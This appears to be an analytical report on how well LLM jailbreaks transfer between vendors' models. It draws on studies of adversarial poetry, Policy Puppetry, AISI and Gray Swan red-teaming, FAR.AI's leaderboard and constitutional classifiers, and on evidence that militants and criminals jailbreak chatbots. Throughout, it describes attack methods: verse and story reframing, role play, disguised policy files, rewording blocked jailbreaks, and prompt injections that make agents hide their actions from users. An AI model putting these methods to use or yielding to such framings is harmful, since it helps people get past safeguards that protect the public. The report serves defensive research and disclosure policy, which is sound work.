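The broadest comparison of vendors is *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2025), by Bisconti, Prandi and other Italian researchers at Icaro Lab and two universities. They sent harmful requests in verse to 25 models from nine vendors, using the vendors' default safety settings and allowing one message and one answer per prompt. They wrote 20 poems by hand and had DeepSeek R1, an open-weight Chinese model, turn 1,200 requests from a standard safety test into verse with one fixed instruction. Three open-weight models judged the answers by majority vote, and five people checked a sample of 600. The table gives the attack success rates for the 1,200 requests.

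| Vendor | Plain request | Same request in verse |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.1% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI | 1.8% | 8.7% |
| xAI | 11.9% | 35.0% |
| Meta | 8.3% | 46.5% |
| Moonshot AI | 6.1% | 52.2% |
| Qwen | 6.3% | 62.2% |
| Google | 8.9% | 65.8% |
| Mistral AI | 21.9% | 70.7% |
| DeepSeek | 9.9% | 72.0% |
| All 25 models | 8.1% | 43.1% |

Prompts written in verse succeeded almost fourteen times as often on DeepSeek's models as on Anthropic's. On Claude Haiku 4.5, they succeeded less often than plain prose, at 0.6% compared with 2.3%. The paper nonetheless says the effect held for every architecture and alignment strategy tested, and uses the word "universal" in its title. Its data support the weaker claim that verse greatly weakened refusals in models from seven of the nine vendors.

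Attack success rates on plain requests poorly predicted success rates on poems. Qwen3-Max gave harmful answers to 2.9% of the plain requests, close to the 2.0% to 2.3% for the three Claude models, but it gave harmful answers to 55% of the poems. A vendor that tests its model only on plain requests can therefore badly underestimate how vulnerable it is.

The handwritten poems did much better against the well-defended models. They worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5 45% of the time, compared with 9.7% for the automatic verse, and on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b 50% of the time, compared with 8.9%. Their average success rate was about 30% on Anthropic's models and 92% on DeepSeek's, a ratio of about three to one. The handwritten poems also contained different requests, so skill may not explain the whole difference, and with only 20 poems, each one accounts for five percentage points. Still, the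 gap between vendors seems to shrink when the attacker puts in more work.

Smaller models refused poems more often than larger ones from the same vendor. The attack success rate on the 1,200 requests in verse was 1.5% for GPT-5 nano, 3.7% for GPT-5 mini and 6.1% for GPT-5. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that small models may not understand the requests behind the metaphors. That would fit the idea that these attacks depend on a model's capability, though the researchers did not test it.

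In *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales*, the same group (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 handwritten science-fiction tales, each with a harmful request hidden in the plot and a request for literary analysis. They reported an average success rate of 71.3% across 26 models, 25 of which had been in the poetry study. The rate was 47.5% for Anthropic, 86.7% for Google and 91.2% for both Qwen and Meta. OpenAI's models ranged from 35% to 57%, although the poems had worked on GPT-5 and its smaller versions no more than 10% of the time. Model size made no substantial difference this time, which weakens the idea that larger models are generally more vulnerable to literary attacks.

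The 71.3% appears in a table that covers only the ten best-performing tales of the 40. If it is the average for those ten alone, it is the success rate an attacker gets after trying many tales and keeping the best. That is a realistic way to attack, but it would make the comparison with the poems' 62% unreliable.

In a larger test in April 2026, Galisai and colleagues had a model rewrite standard harmful requests in five literary and scholarly styles, including theological debate, bureaucratic prose and stream of consciousness, and sent them to 31 models. The attack success rate was 3.8% for the original requests and about 55% for the rewritten ones, ranging from 37% for stream of consciousness to 65% for theological debate. Anthropic's models had the lowest rate on rewritten requests, 16.7%, followed by those of the Chinese company MiniMax at 29.2%. OpenAI's and Qwen's models were both around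 42%, and several vendors' were above 65%.

OpenAI's rate had been 8.7% for automatically generated verse five months earlier. The two studies tested different sets of models, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a model that resists poetry can still fail on other styles. Anthropic had the lowest average in all three studies, but its average ranged from 5% to 47.5% depending on the style and how the researchers chose the prompts. A report of one successful poem is therefore much less useful to a vendor than a report that describes the whole family of attacks.

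*Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (2026) found that no single poetic device was necessary or sufficient for a jailbreak in verse to work. Models recognized the literary format but failed to detect harmful content when enough irregularities of form accumulated. A filter for rhyme or metaphor would therefore be easy to avoid.

### Seventeen consumer products

All of these experiments sent requests to models rather than to the websites most people use. *Investigating LLM Jailbreaking of Popular Generative AI Web Products*, from the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested 17 popular consumer products, with results as of November 2024. Researchers typed known jailbreaks into each product by hand. For each of eight goals, such as obtaining malware or leaking private data, they tried eight strategies, with five prompts per strategy and five tries per prompt. People read every answer to decide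 whether it counted as a success.

Two single-message strategies worked well: storytelling succeeded in 52% to 74% of tries, depending on the goal, and role play in 49% to 70%. "Do Anything Now" succeeded in only 7.5% to 9.2%, and Palo Alto Networks thinks vendors probably trained their models against it. Since "Do Anything Now" is also a persona, vendors had apparently learned to block one famous wording while role play in general still worked about half the time or more. This matters for the decision to publish because the exact text of a jailbreak may stop being useful much sooner than a description of how it works.

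When the goal was harmful content, conversations that escalate over several messages succeeded in 40% to 55% of tries, compared with 21% to 28% for single messages. However, the researchers compared the two multi-message strategies they had found most effective with six single-message ones, including weak ones such as "Do Anything Now". Storytelling on its own did better than either multi-message strategy.

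The company withheld the products' names to avoid creating a false impression of particular providers, so readers cannot see how vendors differed or how many products ran on the same underlying model. The 17 vulnerable products may therefore have run on far fewer than 17 independent models.

### Claims that a jailbreak works on every model

In April 2025, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer announced a jailbreak they called Policy Puppetry, which disguises a request as a configuration or policy file and adds role play. *Novel Universal Bypass for All Major LLMs* (McCauley, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) lists 21 models from eight vendors and marks the attack as effective on every one. Futurism's *Enriching Uranium With Dr. Cuddy* repeated the claim that the attack could bypass safeguards "across all major frontier AI models". Cyber Security News' *New Inception Jailbreak Attack Bypasses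 ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, & Copilot* described a jailbreak that worked with nearly identical prompts on eight vendors' services.

HiddenLayer's attack worked on OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro only after what the researchers call minor adjustments to the prompt. In the post's examples, the harmful request is considerably more elaborate for the more advanced models. At most 18 of the 21 results therefore show the same text transferring, and the other three show the technique transferring with a modified prompt.

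Attacks often have to be adapted to each model. *PIG* (2025) compared 29 published jailbreak methods and found that the best ones for Llama 2 and Llama 3 differed, even though both are Meta models. The persona and poetry studies are stronger evidence of transfer in the strict sense because the researchers sent every model the same prompts.

HiddenLayer's table also contains only "yes" answers. The post includes screenshots of successes but does not give the number of requests or tries, the judge, or any success rate. A "yes" could mean that a prompt works every time or that it worked once in fifty tries. By that standard, Anthropic would also get a "yes" in the poetry study, where the attacks' success rate against its models was 5.2%, a fourteenth of the rate for DeepSeek's. The Star's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (2026), reprinted from the New York Times, reported that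 researchers had used poetic language to trick 31 AI systems. That is the number of models in Galisai and colleagues' benchmark, where success varied widely by vendor.

The definition of success can change a result more than the choice of model does. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three open-weight models and scored the same kinds of answers in different ways. Attacks that use less common languages succeeded 96.0% of the time when the judge only searched for certain keywords, and 2.7% of the time when a model judged harmfulness by a stricter standard. When the researchers collected 100 answers to each request without changing its wording, the success rate was 100% under the keyword test and 50% under the stricter judge. Changing the number and arrangement of tries alone reversed the ranking of two attacks.

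Model judges disagree too. *JailMeter* (2026) applied eight judging methods to the same answers and counted a success only if the model understood the malicious intent and answered completely. By that standard, only 53% of the answers marked as successful by the judge from HarmBench, a widely used benchmark, were successes. *AlcaTRAz* (2026) concludes that researchers have no generally accepted way to decide whether a jailbreak has succeeded.

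The poetry study counted a response as unsafe if the model willingly engaged with a harmful request, even if the answer contained no usable instructions. Bisconti and colleagues consider their rates a lower bound because they judged conservatively, but they acknowledge that model judges tend to overstate harm. The differences between vendors are more reliable than the rates because the same judges scored every vendor.

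HiddenLayer also sells protection against the problem it reported. Its post recommends the company's own monitoring platform, and a companion article, *Universal Bypass Discovery* (Sestito, 2025), argues that developers would find the flaw extremely difficult to fix and presents the platform as the answer. Palo Alto Networks sells defences too, but its study is more convincing because it gives the number of attempts and how people scored them, and because it reports results that do not help sales, such as success rates near zero for extracting private data. Model vendors have the opposite incentive, to describe their models as well protected. Readers should check both kinds of claim for the same facts: which model versions were tested, how many requests and tries were made, who judged them, and whether the prompt changed between models.

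An Anthropic spokesperson told the New York Times that Claude has several layers of protection and that "bypassing one doesn't bypass the others". This is a fair criticism of tests that examine only a model's answers, since Anthropic also monitors accounts and bans some of them. It does not rebut the test of consumer products, where the researchers faced whatever filters the companies had in place in 2024 and still got through all 17. Some vendors have since built more heavily guarded systems. Tests designed to break those systems would be needed to show whether attackers can get past them.

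## Red-team campaigns against deployed systems

Vendors, governments and contest organisers pay skilled people to attack AI systems and report what works, a practice the industry calls red-teaming. The best-known result is that every system eventually fails, which readers easily mistake for evidence of transfer. Suppose a tester gets ten publishers' reading assistants to reveal the murderer's name. If one trick worked on all ten, every publisher needed the same warning. But if the tester used a different trick on each, nothing transferred, and warning one publisher about its trick would not have helped the other nine. The time spent doesn't distinguish these cases, since ten assistants could each take an hour to break by unrelated means. Deciding how many vendors to contact requires knowing whether the same trick worked on more than one system.

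### Minutes for one model, hours for another

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has attacked, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. The answers its testers obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. But the time AISI's experts needed to find the jailbreaks varied greatly. The table combines figures from the report with some that Davies gave in a talk.

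| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
| Recent models from different vendors | about 30 minutes | about 5 hours |
| One model, different kinds of harm | about 10 minutes (other harms) | about 5 hours (biological misuse) |

In the six-month comparison, the testers broke the older model with a public jailbreak but had to invent a new one for the newer model. AISI's results on 2026 models are in the same range. CNAS reports that AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. On Claude Fable 5, AISI needed hours to find a jailbreak for single exchanges and days to extend it to long agentic tasks.

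If jailbreaks transferred uniformly, these times would not differ so much. An experienced team first tries the jailbreaks it already knows, which takes minutes, and stops if one works. When a model takes seven hours to break, those jailbreaks have presumably failed, including whatever broke the weaker model in ten minutes. The times don't show whether jailbreaks transfer in the other direction, since one that took seven hours to find might work on the weaker model immediately. Davies also calls time a rough measure, and it reflects the skill of one team. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer.

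A single model's robustness varies by type of harm because vendors aim some safeguards, such as extra classifiers, at particular harms. A jailbreak may transfer to a second vendor's model for one kind of harm but fail for biology, so a useful report lists the harms the finder tried. The UK AI Security Institute attributes most of the variation in robustness to how much effort vendors put into their defences. In data from a public competition, a model's general capability explained only about 10% of the variation.

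### Which attacks carried over in public competitions

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on the competition that Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025 with sponsorship from AISI and several vendors. Its first author, Andy Zou, was also first author of the 2023 suffix paper. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records. The models acted as agents with simulated tools in 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed on every kind of misbehaviour the organisers had chosen.

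The researchers then ran attacks that had broken one model against the others. Attacks that worked on the more robust models tended to work on weaker ones too. Models from the same vendor shared weaknesses, and the least robust models were vulnerable to attacks developed on many other models. The researchers also selected 4,700 successful attacks as a test set. Within ten tries from this set, most models failed in nearly every scenario. This is weaker evidence than it appears that the same effort breaks many systems, because the contestants had already spent most of the effort finding the attacks.

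*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor campaign in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Each attack was a prompt injection hidden in an email, file or web page that the agent reads. In most scenarios, the attack also had to make the agent conceal its actions from its user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others.

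| Model the attacks first broke | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (44 attacks) | not a transfer | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | over 10% | up to 69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 1–5% | over 10% on every model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on weaker models |

Ball and colleagues found a similar asymmetry with suffixes, but could not tell whether it came from strong attacks or from one easy target. The competition data include several strong and several weak models on each side of the transfer. Attacks that broke Opus 4.5 generally did better on weak models than attacks that broke Qwen, which suggests that the strength of the attack matters as well as the weakness of the target.

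Some of the difference may come from the scenarios. In the main rounds Opus 4.5 failed in only 13 of 37, so the 44 attacks that broke it come from scenarios where even the most robust model failed, and those scenarios may be easier to attack on every model. Participants could also adapt what had worked on one model for use on another. On the other hand, the researchers ran each attack only once per model, and attacks often failed when repeated on the model they had first broken. A single failure on a second model is therefore weak evidence that an attack doesn't transfer.

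Some attacks worked across scenarios and models with almost no change in wording. The largest family had 63 nearly identical submissions, all from one participant. Together they succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A single skilled person can therefore expose weaknesses in many vendors' models.

The contest gives limited evidence about jailbreaks of guarded services. It involved prompt injection, which turns an agent against its own user, while a jailbreak serves the user. The organisers also asked vendors to switch off their classifiers, so the results concern only the resistance that vendors train into their models.

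Gray Swan used its transfer results to decide what to publish. It released 95 attacks on Qwen that had not worked on any closed model. It gave participating vendors the attacks on their own models and on open-weight ones, and gave the full data to AISI and its US counterpart. Vendors therefore did not receive attacks on their rivals' closed models, even though those on Opus 4.5 were the most likely to work on other models.

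According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan held further contest rounds through August 2026, and in October it launched a challenge with $300,000 in prizes.

### The same 1,500 attacks on four guarded models

In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that combinations of simple, public techniques had produced tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks on two of four frontier models. Gleave also co-wrote the study behind this statement, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), which is the technical report for the FAR.AI leaderboard. The researchers used the vendors' APIs and left the vendors' safeguards in place, so the study tests transfer under conditions that the competition excluded.

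A program assembled 1,000 attacks at random from 67 mostly public techniques, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500 without tailoring them to any model. All 1,500 were tested on all four models in three stages, and only attacks that did well on a few requests advanced to the full set. To count as universal, an attack had to reach FAR.AI's 75% threshold on 72 requests about one kind of harm.

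| Measure | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Estimated cost of finding one at random | $58 | $278 | over $14,000 | over $14,000 |

The cost row comes partly from *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. It assumes an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools, so it is more useful for comparing models than for estimating what an attack would cost.

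Both weak models, Grok and Gemini, faced the same 500 expert attacks, so at least 116 of the attacks (385 + 231 − 500) must have been universal on both, though possibly for different kinds of harm. The attacks therefore transferred widely between two vendors' models, but none was universal on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone who had tested only Grok and Gemini might have decided that every vendor needed an urgent warning.

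Timm and colleagues usually rewrote public techniques instead of copying them, because they expect vendors to block widely circulated prompts and think the mechanism is what transfers. Some mechanisms raised success on both weak models for all kinds of harm, while others helped only for some combinations of model and harm. Ten of the expert attacks were universal for biological requests on Grok 4.3 and none were on Grok 4.5, but the newer model was at least as vulnerable as the older one for the other four kinds of harm.

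Compared with human labels on 600 answers, the automated judges counted 2.3% of failures as successes and missed about 24% of real successes, so the counts for the weak models are probably too low. The researchers did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate, so the capability gain is unmeasured.

The zeros support a narrower conclusion than the large counts, because the researchers left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which they expect to work better on strong defences. Both models with zero counts have failed in other tests. AISI jailbroke Claude Fable 5, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak that obtained help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol. So every system can be jailbroken, even though the same attacks don't work on all of them.

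The comparison also cannot show how much of the difference comes from classifiers. Timm and colleagues attribute the difference to more than a year of work on layered defences at Anthropic and OpenAI, but those companies also train their models differently from Google and SpaceXAI. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, Claude models were the most robust even with classifiers switched off, so part of their advantage comes from the models themselves.

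### Anthropic's 1,700 hours

Comparing one model with and without classifiers gives better evidence of their effect. In one such comparison, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's first classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. A jailbreak transferred from another vendor's model must also get past the classifiers, which its inventor had no reason to plan for.

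*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested four generations of constitutional classifiers by paying people to break them. Participants looked for one strategy that would get the guarded model to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A strategy counted as a high-risk vulnerability if the model answered more than five of the eight with at least half the detail of an unguarded model, and as a universal jailbreak if it answered all eight.

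| Classifier system | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for inputs and outputs | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Cheap first check, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Final version, which also reads the model's activations | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The final version protected Claude Sonnet 4.5 through about 1,736 hours of attacks, which makes it the clearest counterexample to the idea that any model can be jailbroken within hours. It flagged 0.05% of requests in a month of ordinary traffic, so this protection did not depend on refusing many users.

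The zero is less decisive than it looks, partly because the final version also faced the fewest attempts. At the first system's rate of failure, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and if attempts were independent, chance alone would produce one or none about 12% of the time. The result also depends on how a universal jailbreak is defined. The one vulnerability found produced answers to at least six of eight questions, or 75%, which is about the share FAR.AI requires for a universal jailbreak.

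According to a footnote in the paper, experts outside the paid program did find universal jailbreaks for the third system, using automated tools and substantial effort. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that an automated attack had found universal jailbreaks against both Anthropic's classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. Such a tool can break several vendors' systems even if no single jailbreak transfers, because it can find a new one for each target. Publishing the tool would therefore expose more vendors than publishing any one jailbreak it had found.

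Jailbreaks that get past a classifier can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two jailbreaks that hide a request and its answer from the classifiers. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a test of graduate-level science fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. Defenders can't rely on this effect, because the universal jailbreaks that AISI found caused little loss of accuracy, and Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which the loss disappears as models become more capable.

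These campaigns do not show whether a jailbreak that takes experts many hours to find against one vendor's strongest classifiers would also get past another vendor's. The competition results suggest that it would probably work on less robust models, at least those without classifiers. Someone who breaks a well-guarded model therefore has more reason to contact other vendors than someone who breaks a weak one. A few careful trials on other models would be better evidence of transfer than the hours spent on the attack or the reputation of the model it broke.

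## Evidence on attackers' use of published jailbreaks

Testers keep going until they find a jailbreak that works, but someone who wants to build a bomb or break into a company may copy one from a forum, get one from an associate or invent one, and sometimes the model answers without one. If attackers mostly copy, publishing a jailbreak helps them directly, but if they mostly don't rely on published jailbreaks, withholding one protects fewer people than it seems to.

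### Prompts shared online

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023. The prompts came from three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two existing datasets. They classified 1,405 as jailbreaks, mostly from users' own tags. Three people checked a sample of 400 prompts and agreed with one another almost perfectly on which were jailbreaks.

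Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks, 79% did so only once, but 28 kept sharing them for more than 100 days. The most active account posted 36 jailbreaks over 250 days and quickly extended them from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

Shen and colleagues grouped the jailbreaks into 131 families by similarity of wording. More than 90% of the families had fewer than nine members, and these circulated for 42 days on average. The 11 largest circulated for 208 days. Jailbreaks usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached websites about 23 days later. One family took 109 days to get from Discord to the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit, probably because its users had asked each other to keep the prompts off public platforms to avoid detection. A vendor that watches only public sites can therefore find a jailbreak months after users start sharing it.

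The researchers tested five jailbreaks from each of the 11 largest families on six models from five developers, using 390 forbidden questions. Five of the 55 succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of these had been online for over 240 days. Most of the jailbreaks were written for ChatGPT, yet the best one on each of the other four models succeeded at least 91% of the time. These rates overstate how much the jailbreaks added, because the questions covered matters such as legal advice and political campaigning, and without any jailbreak GPT-3.5 answered 41% of them and Google's PaLM-2 answered 53%.

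After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, 71% of the jailbreaks succeeded less than 10% of the time. The researchers then reworded the most effective ones. Changing 1% of the words raised their success rate from 48% to 52%, changing 5% raised it to 78%, and changing 10% raised it to 86%. The update was therefore less effective against people who edited published jailbreaks than against people who pasted them unchanged.

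*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) collects 3,900 jailbreaks dated February to December 2023, partly from Shen and colleagues' collection and partly from an archived website, sampled according to users' votes. A detector trained on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% nine months later. When the researchers retrained a detector every week on its own judgments, with no new human labels, its misses fell from 4% to 0.3%. This worked because the shared jailbreaks changed slowly. The dataset leaves out optimized suffixes, which Piet and colleagues consider rarer in practice because they take more resources and expertise to produce. The researchers also assumed that attackers would not adapt to the detector, which is a weak assumption for determined attackers.

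Forum data mostly describe curious people, so evidence about people who intend harm has to come from other sources. According to a survey of chatbot users, *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), many people jailbreak to explore boundaries, to entertain themselves or to get information the chatbot has refused. Its figures imply that about a quarter of the users had tried jailbreaking.

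### Militants, spies and criminals

Many reports of militants using jailbreaks go back to one study. Juelich's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026) recounts interviews from summer 2025 and early 2026 in which former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist movement in Nigeria, described their use of AI. The full study, from the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, draws on 57 interviews with 27 people, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's statement that Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking appears to rest on this study too, so these reports do not independently confirm one another. Secondary accounts also introduce errors. For example, Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates most of the interviews to 2023 and 2024,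 which conflicts with Juelich's dates.

The former members said that foreign operatives came to their camps between 2023 and 2025 to teach selected commanders how to prompt and jailbreak AI systems. One session had 30 to 50 participants. The former members said the tools included ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek, and described using them to design explosives, troubleshoot weapons and plan attacks. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes the study's assessment that similar training "has likely reached other affiliates" of the Islamic State. This assessment is inferred from how the organisation shares other skills.

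The study does not measure how much AI improved the groups' capabilities, and HSToday notes that it does not assess whether the same tactics would get past the latest safeguards. Other experts doubt that the gain is large. In DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026), Rueben Dass, a researcher in Singapore, said that a would-be terrorist can fairly easily find bomb-making information elsewhere online. Adam Hadley, who directs the monitoring group Tech Against Terrorism, acknowledged this but said that a chatbot, unlike a manual, can act as a coach.

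DW also cites two researchers at Moonshot, an organisation that works against online threats, who found supporters of extremist groups exchanging jailbreak prompts on Telegram and coordinating ways to get chatbots to answer.

AI companies see a different set of cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations by attackers ranging from suspected state spies to lone activists, which the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The table lists three of these operations alongside the militant cases.

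| Case | Where the method came from | How the attackers kept getting help |
|---|---|---|
| Boko Haram factions | Jihadist trainers, whose own sources are unknown | Asked the trainers, changed accounts |
| Extremist supporters on Telegram | Prompts that members shared | Coordinated strategies, shared subscriptions |
| Russian propaganda operator in the Central African Republic | The operator's own rewording | Gave Claude a milder version of a refused request |
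| French-speaking activist attacking European parties | A public framework for running hacking agents | Rotated stolen API keys |
| Russian-speaking extortionist attacking AI companies | A public framework for running hacking agents | Used keys stolen from victims |

None of the accounts identifies a published jailbreak as the method used. The trainers may well have taken their jailbreaks from public sites, but nobody has reported that they did. The propaganda operator asked Claude to name real people as militants and, when it refused, attributed the claims to anonymous sources. The operator found this workaround unaided, and it produced less than the original request would have.

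In the two hacking cases, the published material was software that organises AI agents into an attack. Anthropic found that several operations ran on such frameworks or derivatives of them, but it does not describe a jailbreak in either case. It also caught an extortionist who seemed to be collecting submissions to bug-reporting programs to research particular targets, a sign that attackers read what security researchers write. But the clearest evidence of reuse concerns working tools, which supports treating the release of code as a bigger step than the release of an idea.

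### Moving from one vendor to another

Timm and colleagues warn that terrorists stopped by one model's safeguards could look for another that will help. This is plausible, and Boko Haram's AI units had the means, since they managed accounts and paid subscriptions on several platforms. But the former members described moving only between accounts after a block, and the activist and the extortionist likewise changed keys. The Discord user who took jailbreaks from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and Bard is better evidence of movement between vendors, though nothing suggests that a block prompted it.

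After tricking an AI vendor's automated testing system into handing over its credentials, the extortionist also used similar techniques on roughly thirty AI companies in about four days, with slight changes for each. These were prompt injections aimed at stealing access, and Anthropic does not report how many of the thirty attempts succeeded. Even so, other companies may have little time to respond once an attacker finds a method that transfers. An embargo of 30 to 90 days would have been far too long to protect them in this case.

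Other tests suggest that an attacker who switched vendors would often succeed without a jailbreak. Tech Against Terrorism sent more than 2,300 requests based on real terrorist uses to 27 models and got usable information for 32% of the requests, according to DW. Presenting the same requests as research raised this to 42%. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about knives, improvised chemical weapons and buying firearms. In November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office reported that its investigators had obtained viable plans for terrorist attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, according to Juelich. These results come from investigators' tests, so they show that attackers could misuse the models but not how often they do.

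Vendors cannot easily see when a user switches to another company's model. Anthropic can see an account stop after a refusal, but it cannot tell whether the user gave up or opened a rival's chatbot. Companies would have to compare records of banned users to find out, so the lack of documented cases is weak evidence that switching is rare.

### Undetected misuse and the missing comparison

A company's threat reports include only the cases it caught. A jailbreak that disguises a request well enough to get past a classifier may also hide the account from investigators, so the reports probably overrepresent careless attackers and underrepresent successful jailbreakers. Anthropic also chose its cases for being notable and novel, and says they are not typical misuse, so researchers cannot use them to estimate how common any method is.

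Anthropic analysed a larger sample of 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It classified 13,873 actions using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of techniques intruders use against computer systems. This sample has a different gap, because ATT&CK covers how the account owners attacked their victims but has no categories for how they persuaded Claude to help, or whether they needed to.

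Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks, but do not describe the jailbreaks or say where they came from, which is the detail that matters for disclosure. A company could investigate this by comparing the prompts of banned accounts with published jailbreaks and checking whether the attempts began before or after publication.

Field data cannot show what attackers would have done if nobody had published a jailbreak, because they only cover what happened once it was public. Someone who copies a jailbreak from a paper might otherwise have found another in an afternoon, or given up. Publication also changes the defence, because vendors train their models against jailbreaks they have seen, as OpenAI apparently did in November 2023.

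### Agents with and without the published attacks

One experiment comes closer to that comparison, using AI agents in place of human attackers. In *Claudini* (2026), researchers gave coding agents a library of 33 published methods for generating adversarial suffixes, along with each method's results. An agent would read the code, write a new variant, test it within a fixed computing budget and use the result to plan the next attempt. It repeated this for about a hundred rounds without human direction.

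The agents first attacked a safeguard classifier that OpenAI had released with open weights. The best published method got 48% of 40 dangerous requests past it, while the best methods from two separate agent runs got 75% and 80% past. The researchers also had agents develop methods on three small models, then applied those methods to a much larger Meta model trained to resist prompt injection. The best succeeded every time, compared with 82% for the strongest published method after tuning. The researchers ran the search methods afresh on the Meta model, with access to its internals, and did not reuse suffixes found on the small models.

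They then repeated the development runs with only the 2023 method from Zou and colleagues in the library. The score was the loss, which measures how far the model is from producing the text the attacker wants, so lower is better.

| Starting point | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All 33 published methods and their results | 0.12 | 1.06 |
| The 2023 method only, plus internet access | 2.12 | 6.03 |

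The strongest published method scored 3.78 as released and 1.70 after automated tuning. Claude Opus 4.6 did much worse without the library but still beat the released version of that method, partly by finding another published attack online. GPT-5.5 mostly adjusted the settings of the method it had and made little progress.

The result bears on publishing code because most of the agents' gains came from merging parts of existing attacks and tuning them, and new ideas were rare. With working code, an agent can run, measure and combine attacks immediately, but it must first implement an attack described only in prose. However, the experiment did not compare code with prose. The full library supplied code, results and a ready-made selection together, and the agents without it could still search the web. The experiment therefore measured the value of a well-organised collection, which is a reason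 for caution about releasing toolkits in particular.

The researchers released all their attacks. They argue that the weaknesses exist regardless, that silence helps only attackers who would find them anyway, and that the risk is limited because the methods need access to the target's internals. Their comparison weakens the second argument, since the agents found much less when they had to start from one method. The third argument is stronger for closed models, although in earlier tests some suffixes from open models also worked on closed ones. The need for internal access doesn't protect open-weight models, including the classifier that the agents broke.

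The more worrying result for someone deciding whether to keep a finding private is that the two best agents, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6, independently arrived at the same idea after starting from the same library. An improvement built from public parts may therefore not stay private for long, because anyone with the same parts and a capable agent can try to build it too. Plain-language jailbreaks may be rediscovered in the same way, since FAR.AI's random combinations of mostly public techniques broke two of four leading models. Rediscovery is not certain, though, because the two runs against OpenAI's classifier used the same agent and library but ended with very different algorithms.

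## Experiments on training and testing with published attacks

If a jailbreak transfers between models, publishing it could help many vendors fix their models. How much it helps depends on what developers can do with the text. They can train a model or classifier on it to block similar requests, or use it to test whether their current safeguards hold.

Suppose the detective publisher reads about the quiz trick online. To train on it, the publisher's engineers have a language model write a thousand imitations, such as crosswords and exam papers about other novels. They mix these with ordinary readers' questions, label every item and train the classifier to tell the two groups apart. They then adjust how suspicious a request must look before the classifier blocks it, so that ordinary readers get no more refusals than before. To test with the trick, the engineers apply it to a fixed list of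 forbidden questions, count how often the assistant names the murderer, and repeat the count after every change. They learn little from testing with a text they have already trained on.

### Defence from one example

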